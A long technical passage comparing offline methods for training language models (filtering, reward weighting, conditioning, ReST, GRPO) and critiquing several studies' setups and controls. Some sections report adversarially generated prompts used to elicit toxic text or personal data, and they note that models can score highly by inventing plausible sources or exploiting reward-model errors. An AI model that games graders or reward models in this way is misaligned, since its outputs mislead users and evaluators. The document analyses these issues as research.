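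Gui and colleagues use half the data to find where high scores stop indicating quality and to set a limit on $N$. They then measure the benefit on the other half, so that they don't choose the limit and judge it on the same ratings. Their check predicted where a limit would help about as well as the reward model's overall ranking accuracy did and, unlike ranking accuracy, it also gives the trainer a limit to use.

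## Experiments that compared all three

Two studies from 2023 compared filtering, reward weighting and conditioning as ways to train language models. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model on scored answers. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used scores from the first step of pretraining 124-million-parameter models. In both studies, conditioning did best overall and reward-weighted regression did badly, though the published settings explain much of reward-weighted regression's poor performance.

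### Fine-tuning on 100,000 scored answers

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on about 100,000 demonstrations to get their SFT model. They trained a reward model of the same size on two public collections of human comparisons, from Anthropic and Open Assistant, and used it to score a mixture of about 100,000 answers. Each offline method started from the SFT model and trained on that mixture. The filter kept answers with a normalised score above 0, reward-weighted regression used $\beta = 5$, and the conditioned model was asked for a reward of 5.0 at test time. PPO used prompts from the same mixture, but the model being trained generated its own answers.

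The test had 160 questions from two benchmarks, Vicuna and MT-bench. Every model answered with greedy decoding, and GPT-4 marked the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Vicuna questions | MT-bench questions | Average | GPU hours, first version of the paper | GPU hours, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 | – | – |
| Filtering | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 | 52.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward weighting | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 | 89 | 64 |
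| Conditioning | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 | 90 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 | 730 | 730 |

Conditioning and PPO are effectively tied, as each won one benchmark. If the difference between two models' marks varies by a point or two from question to question, the standard error of the average difference over 160 questions is about 0.1. The 1.4-point gap between conditioning and reward weighting is therefore far too large to be chance.

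Hu and colleagues also ranked the answers by hand, placing conditioning about level with PPO, followed by filtering, SFT and reward weighting. The table puts SFT ahead of filtering, but filtering comes out ahead both in this ranking and when they convert GPT-4's marks into ranks. The filtered model must therefore have tended to win by small margins and lose by large ones.

The offline methods needed at most about a tenth of PPO's computing time. PPO has to generate an answer to every prompt during training, and each of its four models sits idle part of the time while others run. Hu and colleagues ran PPO on twelve eight-GPU machines and the offline methods on four. They concede that their PPO system was not fully optimised, so a better one would narrow the gap.

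The filtered model took the least time to train because it trained on fewer answers. If training time is proportional to the number of answers, the hours reported in the later version imply that at most 43% passed the filter. The filtered model therefore made fewer than half as many updates as the other two, so the methods differed in more than their losses.

### Two accounts of the same experiment

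The paper's two versions describe the training data differently. In the first, the SFT model wrote 33,300 of the 100,000 answers, while in the later one all the data comes from the demonstration and comparison datasets. The later version also renames filtering and conditioning, and reports 25 fewer GPU hours for every offline method, presumably because the SFT model no longer had to write answers.

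Yet the GPT-4 marks for all five models are identical in both versions, to two decimal places. Retrained models would be very unlikely to get the same marks, so the later version probably reports the original models with a new description of their data. The later version also still lists "generating responses" among the requirements of the offline methods. Readers therefore can't be sure what the mixture contained, which matters for any explanation of the ranking.

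The first version reports that filtering and reward weighting show no clear gain over SFT and may need tuning. The later version concludes more broadly that offline alignment helps.

The two versions also differ on out-of-distribution behaviour, meaning what a model does with text unlike its training data. The first sets the issue aside, and the later one lists it as a limitation. The issue applies directly to conditioning, because most normalised scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5 but the model was tested with a requested score of 5.0. A footnote still calls 5.0 the better choice, but the paper gives no benchmark results for other requested scores.

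### The missing control

With $\beta = 5$, a score of −2.5 gives a weight of 0.61 and a score of 2.5 gives 1.65. The best answers in the mixture therefore counted at most about 2.7 times as much as the worst, and most pairs of answers differed much less in weight. On the common scale of strength, this setting moves the target by a fifth of a standard deviation, whereas the filter moves it by four-fifths. The conditioned model was given a target score higher than any in the data.

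Greedy decoding hides part of this already small effect, because a change in weights alters the output only where it changes which token is most probable.

The reward-weighted run was thus very close to plain SFT on the whole mixture, a control that Hu and colleagues did not run. Their SFT baseline trained only on the demonstrations, while the offline methods also trained on answers from the comparison data, some of which people had rejected. The offline methods therefore differ from the SFT baseline in their data and amount of training as well as their loss.

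If the reward-weighted run stands in for the control, the results look different:

| Model | GPT-4 average | Difference from reward weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weighting, standing in for SFT on the mixture | 5.62 | 0 |
| Filtering | 6.05 | +0.43 |
| SFT on the demonstrations only | 6.45 | +0.83 |
| Conditioning | 7.06 | +1.44 |

On this reading, further training on the mixture lowered the SFT model's score by 0.83 points. Filtering recovered about half of that drop, and conditioning raised the score above the SFT baseline. Filtering would then have been useful even though it scored below the baseline, because it should be compared with training on the same answers unfiltered.

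This is based on a calculation about the weights, not on a trained model. Fine-tuning the SFT model on the same mixture with every weight equal to 1 would test it directly. By the paper's figures, that would take about 64 GPU hours, less than a tenth of what PPO took.

A temperature that made the weights more unequal would test reward weighting itself. At $\beta = 1$, scores of −2.5 and 2.5 give weights of 0.08 and 12.2, so the best answers count about 150 times as much as the worst. Dataset-wide normalisation would become a more serious problem, because most of the weight would go to easy prompts, so a fair test would have to change the normalisation too.

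### What the graders rewarded

The human graders judged richness of content, clarity of presentation and friendliness of tone. They deliberately ignored truthfulness, because the reward model was trained on comparison data that emphasized helpfulness. GPT-4 was instructed to grade on helpfulness, relevance and level of detail.

One of the published questions is whether job creation or technological progress matters more as automation spreads. The reward-weighted model answered only "Technological progress", which GPT-4 scored 4. The SFT model wrote one sentence (5.5), the filtered model two sentences (6), and the conditioned model a balanced paragraph (8.5). PPO wrote the longest answer, with a numbered list (8). Longer answers scored higher, except that PPO's scored below the conditioned model's.

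In another example, the models had to work out step by step how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute. The conditioned model's answer was 200 million, which it attributed to a report by the International Telecommunication Union before going on to mobile subscriptions and data traffic. PPO's answer was 70 billion a day, or about 49 million a minute. At least one of these figures is badly wrong, and neither model worked through an estimate. GPT-4 scored the conditioned model's answer 9 and PPO's 7, with a comment praising the first for relying on a report. A model could score very well under this kind of marking by inventing a plausible source.

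The format of the marking may also have helped conditioning. GPT-4 saw all five answers in one prompt, labelled with the initials of the methods, and the published template puts the conditioned model's answer first. GPT-4 had instructions to disregard order, length and names, but may not have followed them. Shuffling the answers and hiding the labels would have removed this doubt with little effort.

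The ranking still has some value, since people who want a helpful assistant usually prefer a paragraph to two words. But conditioning's lead may depend on how varied the demonstrations were. They included Flan v2, a collection of language tasks whose answers are often a word or a phrase, and the conversational answers of Open Assistant. If the reward model scored longer answers higher, the conditioned model could separate the two styles and produce the conversational one when given a high tag. The reward-weighted model learned a blend in which short answers kept nearly all their weight, and the filter still admitted any short answer that scored above average.

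### Scores during pretraining

Korbak and colleagues wanted a model to learn from bad text without learning to write it. They trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch, each on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were to avoid toxic language, to avoid revealing personal data such as names and phone numbers, and to write Python code that follows PEP8, the language's style guide.

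An automatic scorer rated each sentence of prose or line of code. For toxicity, a classifier gave the probability that a sentence was toxic. For the other two tasks, a program counted personal details or style violations per character. The reward was the negative of the score, so it was 0 for faultless text and lower otherwise.

The study included plain pretraining on the same text, a control missing from Hu and colleagues' work. Besides the three methods, it tested advantage-weighted regression, which subtracts a learned value estimate from each reward and exponentiates the result, and unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of the tokens in bad sentences.

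For conditioning, Korbak and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" token in front of every sentence or line, depending on whether its reward passed a threshold. They left the token off a random 1% of these segments, which slightly improved the model's general ability. When generating text, they supplied the "good" token and set the probability of the "bad" one to zero.

They measured alignment by scoring 4,096 samples from each model. They measured general ability by each model's KL divergence from GPT-3 on text GPT-3 had written. A low divergence means the model predicts text much as GPT-3 does. This measure favours plain pretraining because OpenAI trained GPT-3 that way.

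Conditioning cut the average toxicity score about thirteenfold, from 0.0141 with plain pretraining to 0.0011. It was also the only method that no other scored method beat on both alignment and ability in any of the three tasks. Filtering came first or second for alignment on all three tasks and beat conditioning on code style, but it lost the most general ability of any method on personal data and code style. Korbak and colleagues kept the training budget fixed, so the filtered models were trained on a smaller set of documents several times over.

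Reward-weighted regression and its advantage-weighted variant improved alignment only slightly, and both lost a good deal of ability.

### Why reward weighting did badly again

For each threshold or temperature, Korbak and colleagues chose a learning rate and batch size by training loss, then picked the configuration with the best combination of alignment and ability. For reward-weighted regression, they chose a temperature of 1 for toxicity and 10 for the other tasks.

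Toxicity rewards run from −1 to 0, so with $\beta = 1$ the weights run from 0.37 to 1. A sentence that is certainly toxic still counts more than a third as much as a harmless one. Even a perfectly fitted model could therefore reduce average toxicity by a factor of at most about 2.7, to roughly 0.005, and conditioning reduced it much further.

The weights had even less effect in the other tasks. A 40-character sentence containing one phone number gets a reward of −0.025, and with $\beta = 10$ its weight is 0.998. Unless the rewards were rescaled before they entered the loss, which the paper doesn't mention, training with these weights is almost the same as ordinary pretraining. The appendix plots the trade-off between alignment and ability at several thresholds for filtering and conditioning, but not for different values of $\beta$.

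If the weights were so close to equal, reward weighting should have preserved general ability. The appendix offers a likely reason why it didn't. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and reported average scores:

| Method | Toxicity models | Batch size | Personal-data models | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pretraining | 72.1 | 64 | 72.1 | 64 |
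| Conditioning | 71.4 | 64 | 72.5 | 64 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 64 | 71.4 | 64 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 64 | 72.9 | 64 |
| Advantage weighting | 66.0 | 1,024 | 72.7 | 64 |
| Reward weighting | 58.2 | 1,024 | 70.1 | 64 |

A network with no pretraining scored 53.4, so the reward-weighted toxicity model had learned little of use for these tasks. It had trained at the same learning rate as the plain model but with batches sixteen times larger, which meant a sixteenth as many updates on the same amount of text. In the personal-data experiments, all the batches were the same size and most of the deficit disappeared, leaving reward weighting 2 points below plain pretraining, with a standard deviation of 2.3 across repeated fine-tuning runs. The larger batch size was probably the main cause of the toxicity model's low score.

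### Whole documents against single sentences

Filtering kept or dropped whole documents based on their average scores, while conditioning labelled each sentence or line. Korbak and colleagues found that conditioning worked substantially better with these finer labels than with one label per document, so part of its advantage over filtering may come from having more detailed information.

The thresholds also differed. On personal data, a sentence got the "good" token only if the scorer found nothing in it. The filter's limit, read as an average violation score, allowed documents with roughly one personal detail per 3,500 characters. On code, a "good" line had no violations, while the filter allowed about one per 420 characters. The filtered models therefore trained on some text that was marked with the "bad" token in the conditioned models' training data.

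A filter that worked sentence by sentence, as the tags do, would keep every document but leave the bad sentences out of the loss. Slinko and colleagues later did this with the steps of coding agents. Korbak and colleagues did not test it, although their unlikelihood method comes close on the code task, where it trained normally on good lines and trained against bad ones at a hundredth of full strength. It reduced style violations only slightly, whereas the document filter reduced them more than any other method. Finer filtering would therefore probably not have beaten the document filter on that task. One possible reason is that the model still sees the bad lines as input, and careless code is often followed by more careless code.

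### Hostile prompts and programming problems

Average scores come from text that the model writes without adversarial prompts. To test the models under attack, Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT write prompts designed to bring out bad text. In each of ten rounds, InstructGPT saw earlier prompts, chosen with a preference for the most effective, and wrote new ones like them. The researchers rated each prompt by the target model's average score over 512 responses.

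Conditioning and filtering were the most robust methods overall. On toxicity and personal data, the conditioned model's final score was up to ten times better than that of plain pretraining. Unlikelihood training was the most robust on toxicity and the least robust on personal data. Every model got worse over the rounds, and none had levelled off by the tenth.

The most damaging prompts found for each model give a less favourable picture of conditioning:

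| Task | Worst prompt against plain pretraining | Worst prompt against conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal data | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Code style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

On two tasks, the search found a more damaging prompt for the conditioned model than for the plain one. The code scores are hard to interpret because they cover the prompt as well as the response, so a badly formatted prompt raises them. The personal-data score covers only the response. The prompt that worked there was a list of five e-mail addresses, which is most naturally continued with another address. The "good" token was present and the "bad" one was blocked, but the list was stronger evidence about what came next.

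Conditioning was also no longer the best method on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests that check whether the code works. Plain pretraining did best. When each model had 100 attempts at a problem, only filtering matched it. Conditioning did no better than filtering or either weighted method, and sometimes did worse.

The test conditions may have contributed. The conditioned code model had trained with a token in front of nearly every line, but on HumanEval it received one "good" token at the start and could not produce any more. The researchers also blocked both tokens on the two prose tasks without obvious harm, so this can't be the whole explanation. In addition, the "good" token marks neat code, and neatness is a poor guide to whether code works.

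### Starting early or switching late

Korbak and colleagues also tried starting with plain pretraining and switching to scored training for the last half or the last tenth of the text. This is closer to the fine-tuning that Hu and colleagues did, although a tenth of the pretraining budget is far more than fine-tuning usually gets. Conditioning again worked well. On personal data, the violation score was 0.0013 with conditioning throughout, 0.0018 with conditioning for the last half and 0.0023 with conditioning for the last tenth.

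Conditioning the model from the start made a larger difference under attack. On personal data, the model conditioned from the start did as badly after ten rounds of hostile prompts as a late-switching model did after one. Korbak and colleagues conclude that teaching good behaviour from the outset is better than teaching bad behaviour and then trying to remove it. *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak's doctoral thesis, describes this in Bayesian terms, treating the pretrained model as a prior and conditioning it on human preferences as evidence.

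When new control tokens were introduced late in training, the small model's alignment and ability both dropped for about the next 100 million tokens of text, while it learned what the control tokens meant. The 100,000 answers in the NVIDIA study would have to average 1,000 tokens each to supply that much text. Hu and colleagues wrote their scores as ordinary digits, which their model had already learned. Digits are probably the safer choice for a small fine-tuning set.

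### Where the two studies agree

The agreement on conditioning is more credible because the two experiments were so different. One fine-tuned a large chat model using scores from a reward model trained on human comparisons, and the other pretrained small models using scores from classifiers and counting rules. In both, conditioning trained on the whole dataset but still let the operator request outputs like its better samples. Korbak and colleagues provide the stronger evidence because they had a proper baseline and measured ability separately from alignment.

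In both studies, however, the setup favoured conditioning, which had the most extreme setting in one and finer labels than the filter in the other. Neither study shows how large conditioning's lead over filtering would be if both methods used equally strong settings on the same units of text.

The agreement on reward weighting is much weaker evidence, because both studies used weights so close to equal that the method could barely differ from ordinary training. Neither tested weights that strongly favour good text. Later studies with other weights had more favourable results. Mu and colleagues found that reward weighting matched online training on mathematics at $\beta = 0.1$, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that it did at least as well as filtering on average.

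The studies disagree on filtering. It was a strong method in pretraining, but in fine-tuning its average GPT-4 score fell below the SFT baseline. Korbak and colleagues compared filtering with plain training on the same text, but the fine-tuning study did not, which could explain the difference.

### Partial comparisons since then

No later language-model experiment seems to have compared all three methods. The closest, *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (Sodhi, Wu and colleagues, 2023), compared filtering and conditioning but not reward weighting. It used three collections of customer-service conversations and models of 82 and 355 million parameters. A model trained on the human replies generated new ones. A reply received a reward of 1 if it was close enough in meaning to the human agent's reply, according to an automatic measure, and 0 otherwise.

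Sodhi and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on all the generated replies with equal weight, a control that the NVIDIA study lacked. Filtering and conditioning both raised average reward above the original model's, by 1.5% to 5% depending on the dataset. When the reward has only two values, the two methods have the same ideal target, and Sodhi and colleagues expected conditioning to do better only if the discarded replies contained information that wasn't already in the original model. The two methods performed about equally when given all the generated data, but conditioning did much better when given a small part of it. Chen and colleagues had seen the same pattern in robot control and Atari games.

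*OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) combines reward weighting with Decision Transformer-style conditioning in one model. The model was trained on about 70,000 user-shared conversations, of which GPT-4 had written some 6,000 and GPT-3.5 the rest. Without a reward model, the paper used the source as the score, giving GPT-4's conversations a reward of 1 and the others a lower one. During training, the prompt named the source, and the loss weighted each conversation by an exponential function of its reward. At inference, the prompt asked for the GPT-4 style.

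Their ideal policy for a source $c$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \pi_c(y \mid x, c)\,\exp(r_c/\beta)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the distribution of that source's answers. But $r_c$ is the same for every answer from one source, so the exponential cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, and $\pi^* = \pi_c$. The method therefore has exactly the same target as conditioning alone. The weights affect only how much of the training effort goes to each source. That can still help, since GPT-4 wrote under a tenth of the conversations and those are the ones that users will ask the model to imitate.

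The resulting 13-billion-parameter model had an average win rate of 77.3% on three chat benchmarks, against 54.4% for Vicuna, which was trained from the same base model with ordinary SFT on the same kind of conversations. The gap supports using quality labels on mixed data, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tags from that of the weights. Differences in how the two teams prepared their data may also explain part of the gap.

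Most newer work compares two methods at a time. Qin and Springenberg compare plain SFT on curated data with an importance-weighted version, and *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares filtering with GRPO. Training software has made part of the missing three-way comparison easier to run. The *OpenRLHF* framework (2024) supports both rejection-sampling fine-tuning and conditional SFT, and reward weighting needs only one extra factor in the loss.

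## One batch of samples or repeated rounds

All three methods can train once on a fixed set of scored answers or in repeated rounds. In each round, the latest model writes new answers, and the trainer scores them and trains the model on them. Each round is still offline, but the second round uses scores for answers that the first made more likely, which a single batch can't provide.

### How each method repeats

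Suppose that one round of reward-weighted regression reaches its target exactly, so that $\pi_1 \propto \pi_D\, e^{r/\beta}$. Sampling new answers from $\pi_1$ and weighting them in the same way gives

$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_D\, e^{2r/\beta}$$

In general, $k$ rounds at temperature $\beta$ have the same target as one round at $\beta/k$. They differ in how much data supports that target. With normally distributed rewards, as in the earlier comparison of settings:

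| Training | Mean reward | Effective share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, $\beta = 1$ | +2 | 37% in each round |
| One round, $\beta = 1/2$ | +2 | 1.8% |
| Three rounds, $\beta = 1$ | +3 | 37% in each round |
| One round, $\beta = 1/3$ | +3 | 0.01% |

The calculation assumes that the spread of rewards stays the same from round to round. If the model's answers become more alike, each round raises the reward less. Each round also penalises distance only from the model that generated its data, not from the original data policy. At $\beta = 1$, each round moves the model 0.5 nats from the previous one, but after three rounds it is 4.5 nats from the original data policy.

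Repeating a filter with the same threshold adds nothing if the model fitted the first round's target exactly, since all its new answers already pass. For a second round to change the model, the threshold has to rise or the rule has to be relative, such as keeping the top quarter of the answers to each prompt. Two rounds of that rule have the same target as one round that keeps the top sixteenth.

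With right-or-wrong rewards, raising the threshold has no effect, because every threshold between 0 and 1 gives the same filter, as *Beyond Human Data* (2023) points out. More rounds can still help on prompts where correct answers are rare. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 64 attempts have a 47% chance of including a correct answer. If training on other problems raises its success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 96%.

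To repeat reward-conditioned training, the operator prompts the model with a high reward, scores the resulting answers, tags each with the reward it received and trains on them. Quark does this with quantile tokens, so the top token comes to represent better text as better answers are added. Older answers should stay in the pool to keep the scores varied, because the model would learn little from the tags if all the answers had similar scores.

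### ReST: several thresholds for each batch

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, split the cycle into a "Grow" step, which takes more compute, and "Improve" steps, which take less. In the Grow step, the current model generates many answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. Several Improve steps then train the model on that one batch, using only answers that score above a threshold, which rises with each step. The model from the last Improve step generates the answers for the next Grow step.

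"Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling" tests the method on machine translation. For a German-to-English dataset, the model generated 100 translations of each sentence, about 16 million in all, and the human translations stayed in the training data to keep the model from drifting. Rewards were scaled from 0 to 1, and the filtering thresholds came from the sequence 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Each higher threshold left less data, so each step continued training the previous step's model at a lower learning rate to limit overfitting.

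| Training | Average reward (out of 100) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on human translations | 70.9 | 16 million |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 | 16 million |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps after the second | 83.1 | 32 million |
| PPO | 71.6 | 24 million |

Training on the model's own unfiltered translations raised the reward by only 1 point, so the filter accounts for most of the first round's gain. The second round added 5.3 points on this dataset but only 0.8 on an English-to-Chinese dataset. PPO scored no better than unfiltered training, and its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change.

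Gulcehre and colleagues also varied the loss inside the Improve steps. The plain next-token loss on filtered data gave higher rewards than three losses from offline reinforcement learning. One of these, BVMPO, resembles reward-weighted regression by weighting examples by exponentiated advantages, but it adds a learned value function and a KL penalty. In an appendix, they report that Decision Transformer-style conditioning brought no notable improvement over SFT, but they give neither scores nor settings, so we can't tell whether a different target reward would have worked better.

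Human raters ranked the models differently. They preferred every version of ReST to the SFT baseline, and they rated BVMPO well, which Gulcehre and colleagues attribute to its KL penalty. The paper also concludes that one Grow step was best by human ratings, although a second raised the reward further. The reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's output moves away from the text the reward model was built to judge, and it sometimes gave a higher score to a translation that repeated a sentence. More rounds make the policy more likely to exploit such errors. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest collecting human ratings of the new samples and updating the reward model between rounds, but they did not try this.

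*Beyond Human Data* instead limits drift by restarting training from the original pretrained model in every round, so changes to the parameters don't accumulate. Its method, ReST-EM, still samples from the latest model.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples much more often, drawing new answers for nearly every update. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO limits the size of each update as PPO does, but uses the group's mean reward in place of PPO's critic.

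If two of eight answers are correct, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong ones, whereas a filter would train on the two correct answers and ignore the rest. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so GRPO in effect drops the prompt.

### Filtering against GRPO on the same prompts

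In *Is it RL or Data?* (October 2026), Lakshya Chaudhry compared filtering with GRPO, using the same prompts and answer-checking program for both. Each problem applies a chain of steps to a range of whole numbers. One hard problem takes the numbers from 3 to 51, keeps those divisible by 8, squares them, reverses their digits and asks for the median, which is 652.

Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with LoRA on three sets of prompts. The easy set had 100 problems that the original model solved at least six times in eight attempts. The mixed set had 100 problems, split about equally between easy, medium and hard. The curated set kept the 73 problems from the mixed set that the model solved one to seven times in eight attempts, because GRPO's groups of answers to those problems would include both right and wrong ones.

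For filtering, the original model generated 192 answers to each prompt, and Chaudhry kept the correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 steps, each with eight new answers to each of eight prompts, for a total of 19,200 samples. Filtering used the same number on the easy and mixed sets but only 14,016 on the curated set. Chaudhry tried nine settings for each filtered model and only one recipe for GRPO, so poor tuning of the filtered models probably doesn't explain GRPO's lead.

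The table gives the percentage of 300 test problems solved with greedy decoding, averaged over three seeds for the trained models.

| Training | Easy prompts | Mixed prompts | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Filtering, one batch | 65.9 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| Filtering, three rounds | – | – | 70.1 |
| GRPO | 74.3 | 78.8 | 77.8 |
| GRPO's lead over one batch | 8.4 | 9.2 | 10.9 |

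Filtering a single batch did not clearly beat the original model, though it raised accuracy on randomly sampled answers from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. A control run of GRPO that rewarded any completed answer in the right format, correct or not, reached 60%, so the filtered models may have learned mainly to state an answer and stop.

The largest differences were on hard problems. The original model solved 29% of them, the filtered models 23–30% and the GRPO models 41–58%. The 34 hard prompts made up a third of the mixed set but supplied only 595 (7%) of the 7,961 correct answers kept for training, which helps to explain the gap.

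In the repeated version, Chaudhry ran three rounds on the curated prompts. Each round sampled 64 answers per prompt and continued training from the previous model. This recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The repeated version also trained on more correct answers and for more steps, so fresh samples may not account for the whole gain. The gain is also uncertain because evaluating the same model on a different machine could change accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

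Chaudhry had predicted that choosing the prompts GRPO learns from would recover most of GRPO's advantage. Instead, the filtered model trained on curated prompts scored 2.7 points below the one trained on the full mixed set. That difference is too close to the variation between machines to show that curation hurts, but there is no sign that it helps.

GRPO's lead on the test problems is more secure. Its models wrote longer answers, and more of them were cut off at the 4,352-token limit and counted as wrong. Even if every cut-off answer from the filtered models had been right and every one from GRPO wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate set of harder problems, too many of GRPO's answers were cut off to draw a conclusion.

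The result covers one synthetic task, one model and at most 100 training prompts. The three seeds for each filtered model shared a single batch of samples, so the variation across seeds understates how much a new batch might change the result. The filter also did not limit the number of correct answers per prompt, which let easy prompts dominate. A limit might have narrowed the gap.

Filtering didn't always take less compute to train than GRPO. On the mixed set, it took 7 GPU hours against GRPO's 27, not counting the initial sampling or the search over settings. On the easy set, the filter kept nearly 14,000 answers, and eight passes over them took 21 GPU hours, compared with 15.5 for GRPO.

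### Filtering with fresh samples at every step

Filtering comes much closer to GRPO's accuracy when it also draws new answers throughout training, as Xiong, Yao and colleagues found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025). In each iteration, the current model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 prompts drawn from about 860,000 mathematics problems. RAFT, the repeated form of filtering, trained only on the correct answers, while GRPO trained on all of them. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

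| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT trailed GRPO by 4.0 and 2.5 points, and only RAFT++ nearly closed the gap. RAFT++ also trains only on correct answers, but it weights each token by a clipped probability ratio like the one in A-LoL. Without the clipping, it did worse than plain RAFT.

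Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards is essentially filtered SFT on fresh samples. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so when clipping has no effect, GRPO uses a weighted next-token loss, with positive weights for correct answers and negative weights for wrong ones. Their experiments support this for a version of filtered SFT that makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. Unlike ordinary filtering, this version also trains on the wrong answers.

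Training on correct answers alone trailed GRPO by 2.6 to 4.7 points on GSM8K in tests of four small models. On Countdown, a puzzle that involves reaching a target number with basic arithmetic, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did better with correct answers alone than with GRPO (44.0% against 37.7%), but a 1.5-billion-parameter one did far worse (53.6% against 71.4%).

These results are compatible with Chaudhry's. Both 2025 studies sampled from the current model throughout training and used thousands of prompts, while Chaudhry's filter trained for several epochs on one batch of samples from at most 100 prompts. No run in the October study refreshed a filter's samples as often as GRPO refreshed its own, so the study can't show how much of the gap would remain if both did so equally often.

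### Wrong answers and loss of variety

In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations and fell behind. Its entropy had dropped quickly, so its answers had become more alike and new samples contained less to learn from. When Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit for the Llama model, entropy stayed higher and later performance improved. Loss of variety was therefore at least part of the problem, and training on wrong answers isn't the only remedy.

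In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two halves of the update separately. They trained one model only to raise the probability of its correct answers and another only to lower the probability of its wrong ones, using fresh samples for both. They then measured pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

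Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct answers raised its accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1), but lowered its success rate below the original model's when it had more than eight attempts. Training only against wrong answers improved pass@1 about as much as the other methods did and kept pass@256 at or above the original model's. Qwen3-4B reached a pass@1 of 94.0% on the MATH benchmark without any training on correct answers.

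They explain the difference through the model's logits, the scores that it converts into token probabilities. If the model samples token $y$ with probability $\pi_y$ and the answer earns a reward $R$ of 1 or −1, the update changes the logits in proportion to

$$\Delta z_y \propto R\,\pi_y(1 - \pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v \propto -R\,\pi_v\pi_y \quad (v \ne y)$$

Suppose openings A and B lead to correct solutions and have probabilities of 50% and 20%, while a wrong opening, C, has 30%. Rewarding A changes the logits of A, B and C by +0.25, −0.10 and −0.15, so B becomes less likely even though it is also correct. Penalising C changes them by +0.15, +0.06 and −0.21, so both correct openings become more likely.

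The ideal target of filtering keeps correct answers in their original proportions, so filtering doesn't have to reduce variety, but small batches can reduce it by chance. If one correct method appears in a tenth of the correct answers, four correct samples will include no example of it 66% of the time, and training then makes it rarer in the next round. Chaudhry's batch of 192 answers per prompt would almost always include it on a problem that the model often solves. The loss of variety that Zhu and colleagues found is therefore a stronger warning about repeated filtering than about filtering once.

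Penalising wrong answers works only if the model can already produce better ones. Samineni and colleagues' Qwen models solved almost no Countdown problems before training, and after training on wrong answers alone they solved none. Prompts with no correct sample can also make training less effective. In an ablation with rewards of 1 and −1 and no group average, Xiong and colleagues found that removing prompts whose answers were all wrong brought the largest improvement. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage over that simpler method comes from ignoring such prompts. This can't explain an advantage over correctness filtering, which drops the same prompts.

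### What a fixed dataset could supply

GRPO's lead over one-batch filtering could come from at least three differences: fresh samples, the use of wrong answers, and the choice of prompts. Chaudhry's experiment doesn't fully separate these, and GRPO also had a higher learning rate on the curated prompts. None of these studies included exponential reward weighting or a successful conditioned model, so the table shows what each loss makes possible, not how it has performed against GRPO.

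| Feature of GRPO | Reward-weighted regression on a fixed set | Conditioning on a fixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | No | No |
| Wrong answers | Only as competition between positive weights, unless some weights are negative | Yes, as labelled examples |
| Prompt selection | Yes, by changing the weights | Yes, by dropping or repeating examples |
| Selection that follows the model's progress | No | No |

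An offline loss cannot supply fresh samples, however large the first batch is. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses rewards on stored answers to select partial solutions, then samples new continuations and trains on them with a form of GRPO. This method beat ordinary GRPO on coding benchmarks.

Mukherjee and colleagues' normalised weights can be negative, so they would penalise wrong answers in an offline batch. But because the batch is fixed, training would keep penalising old mistakes after the model had stopped making them, whereas GRPO penalises mistakes the model still makes.

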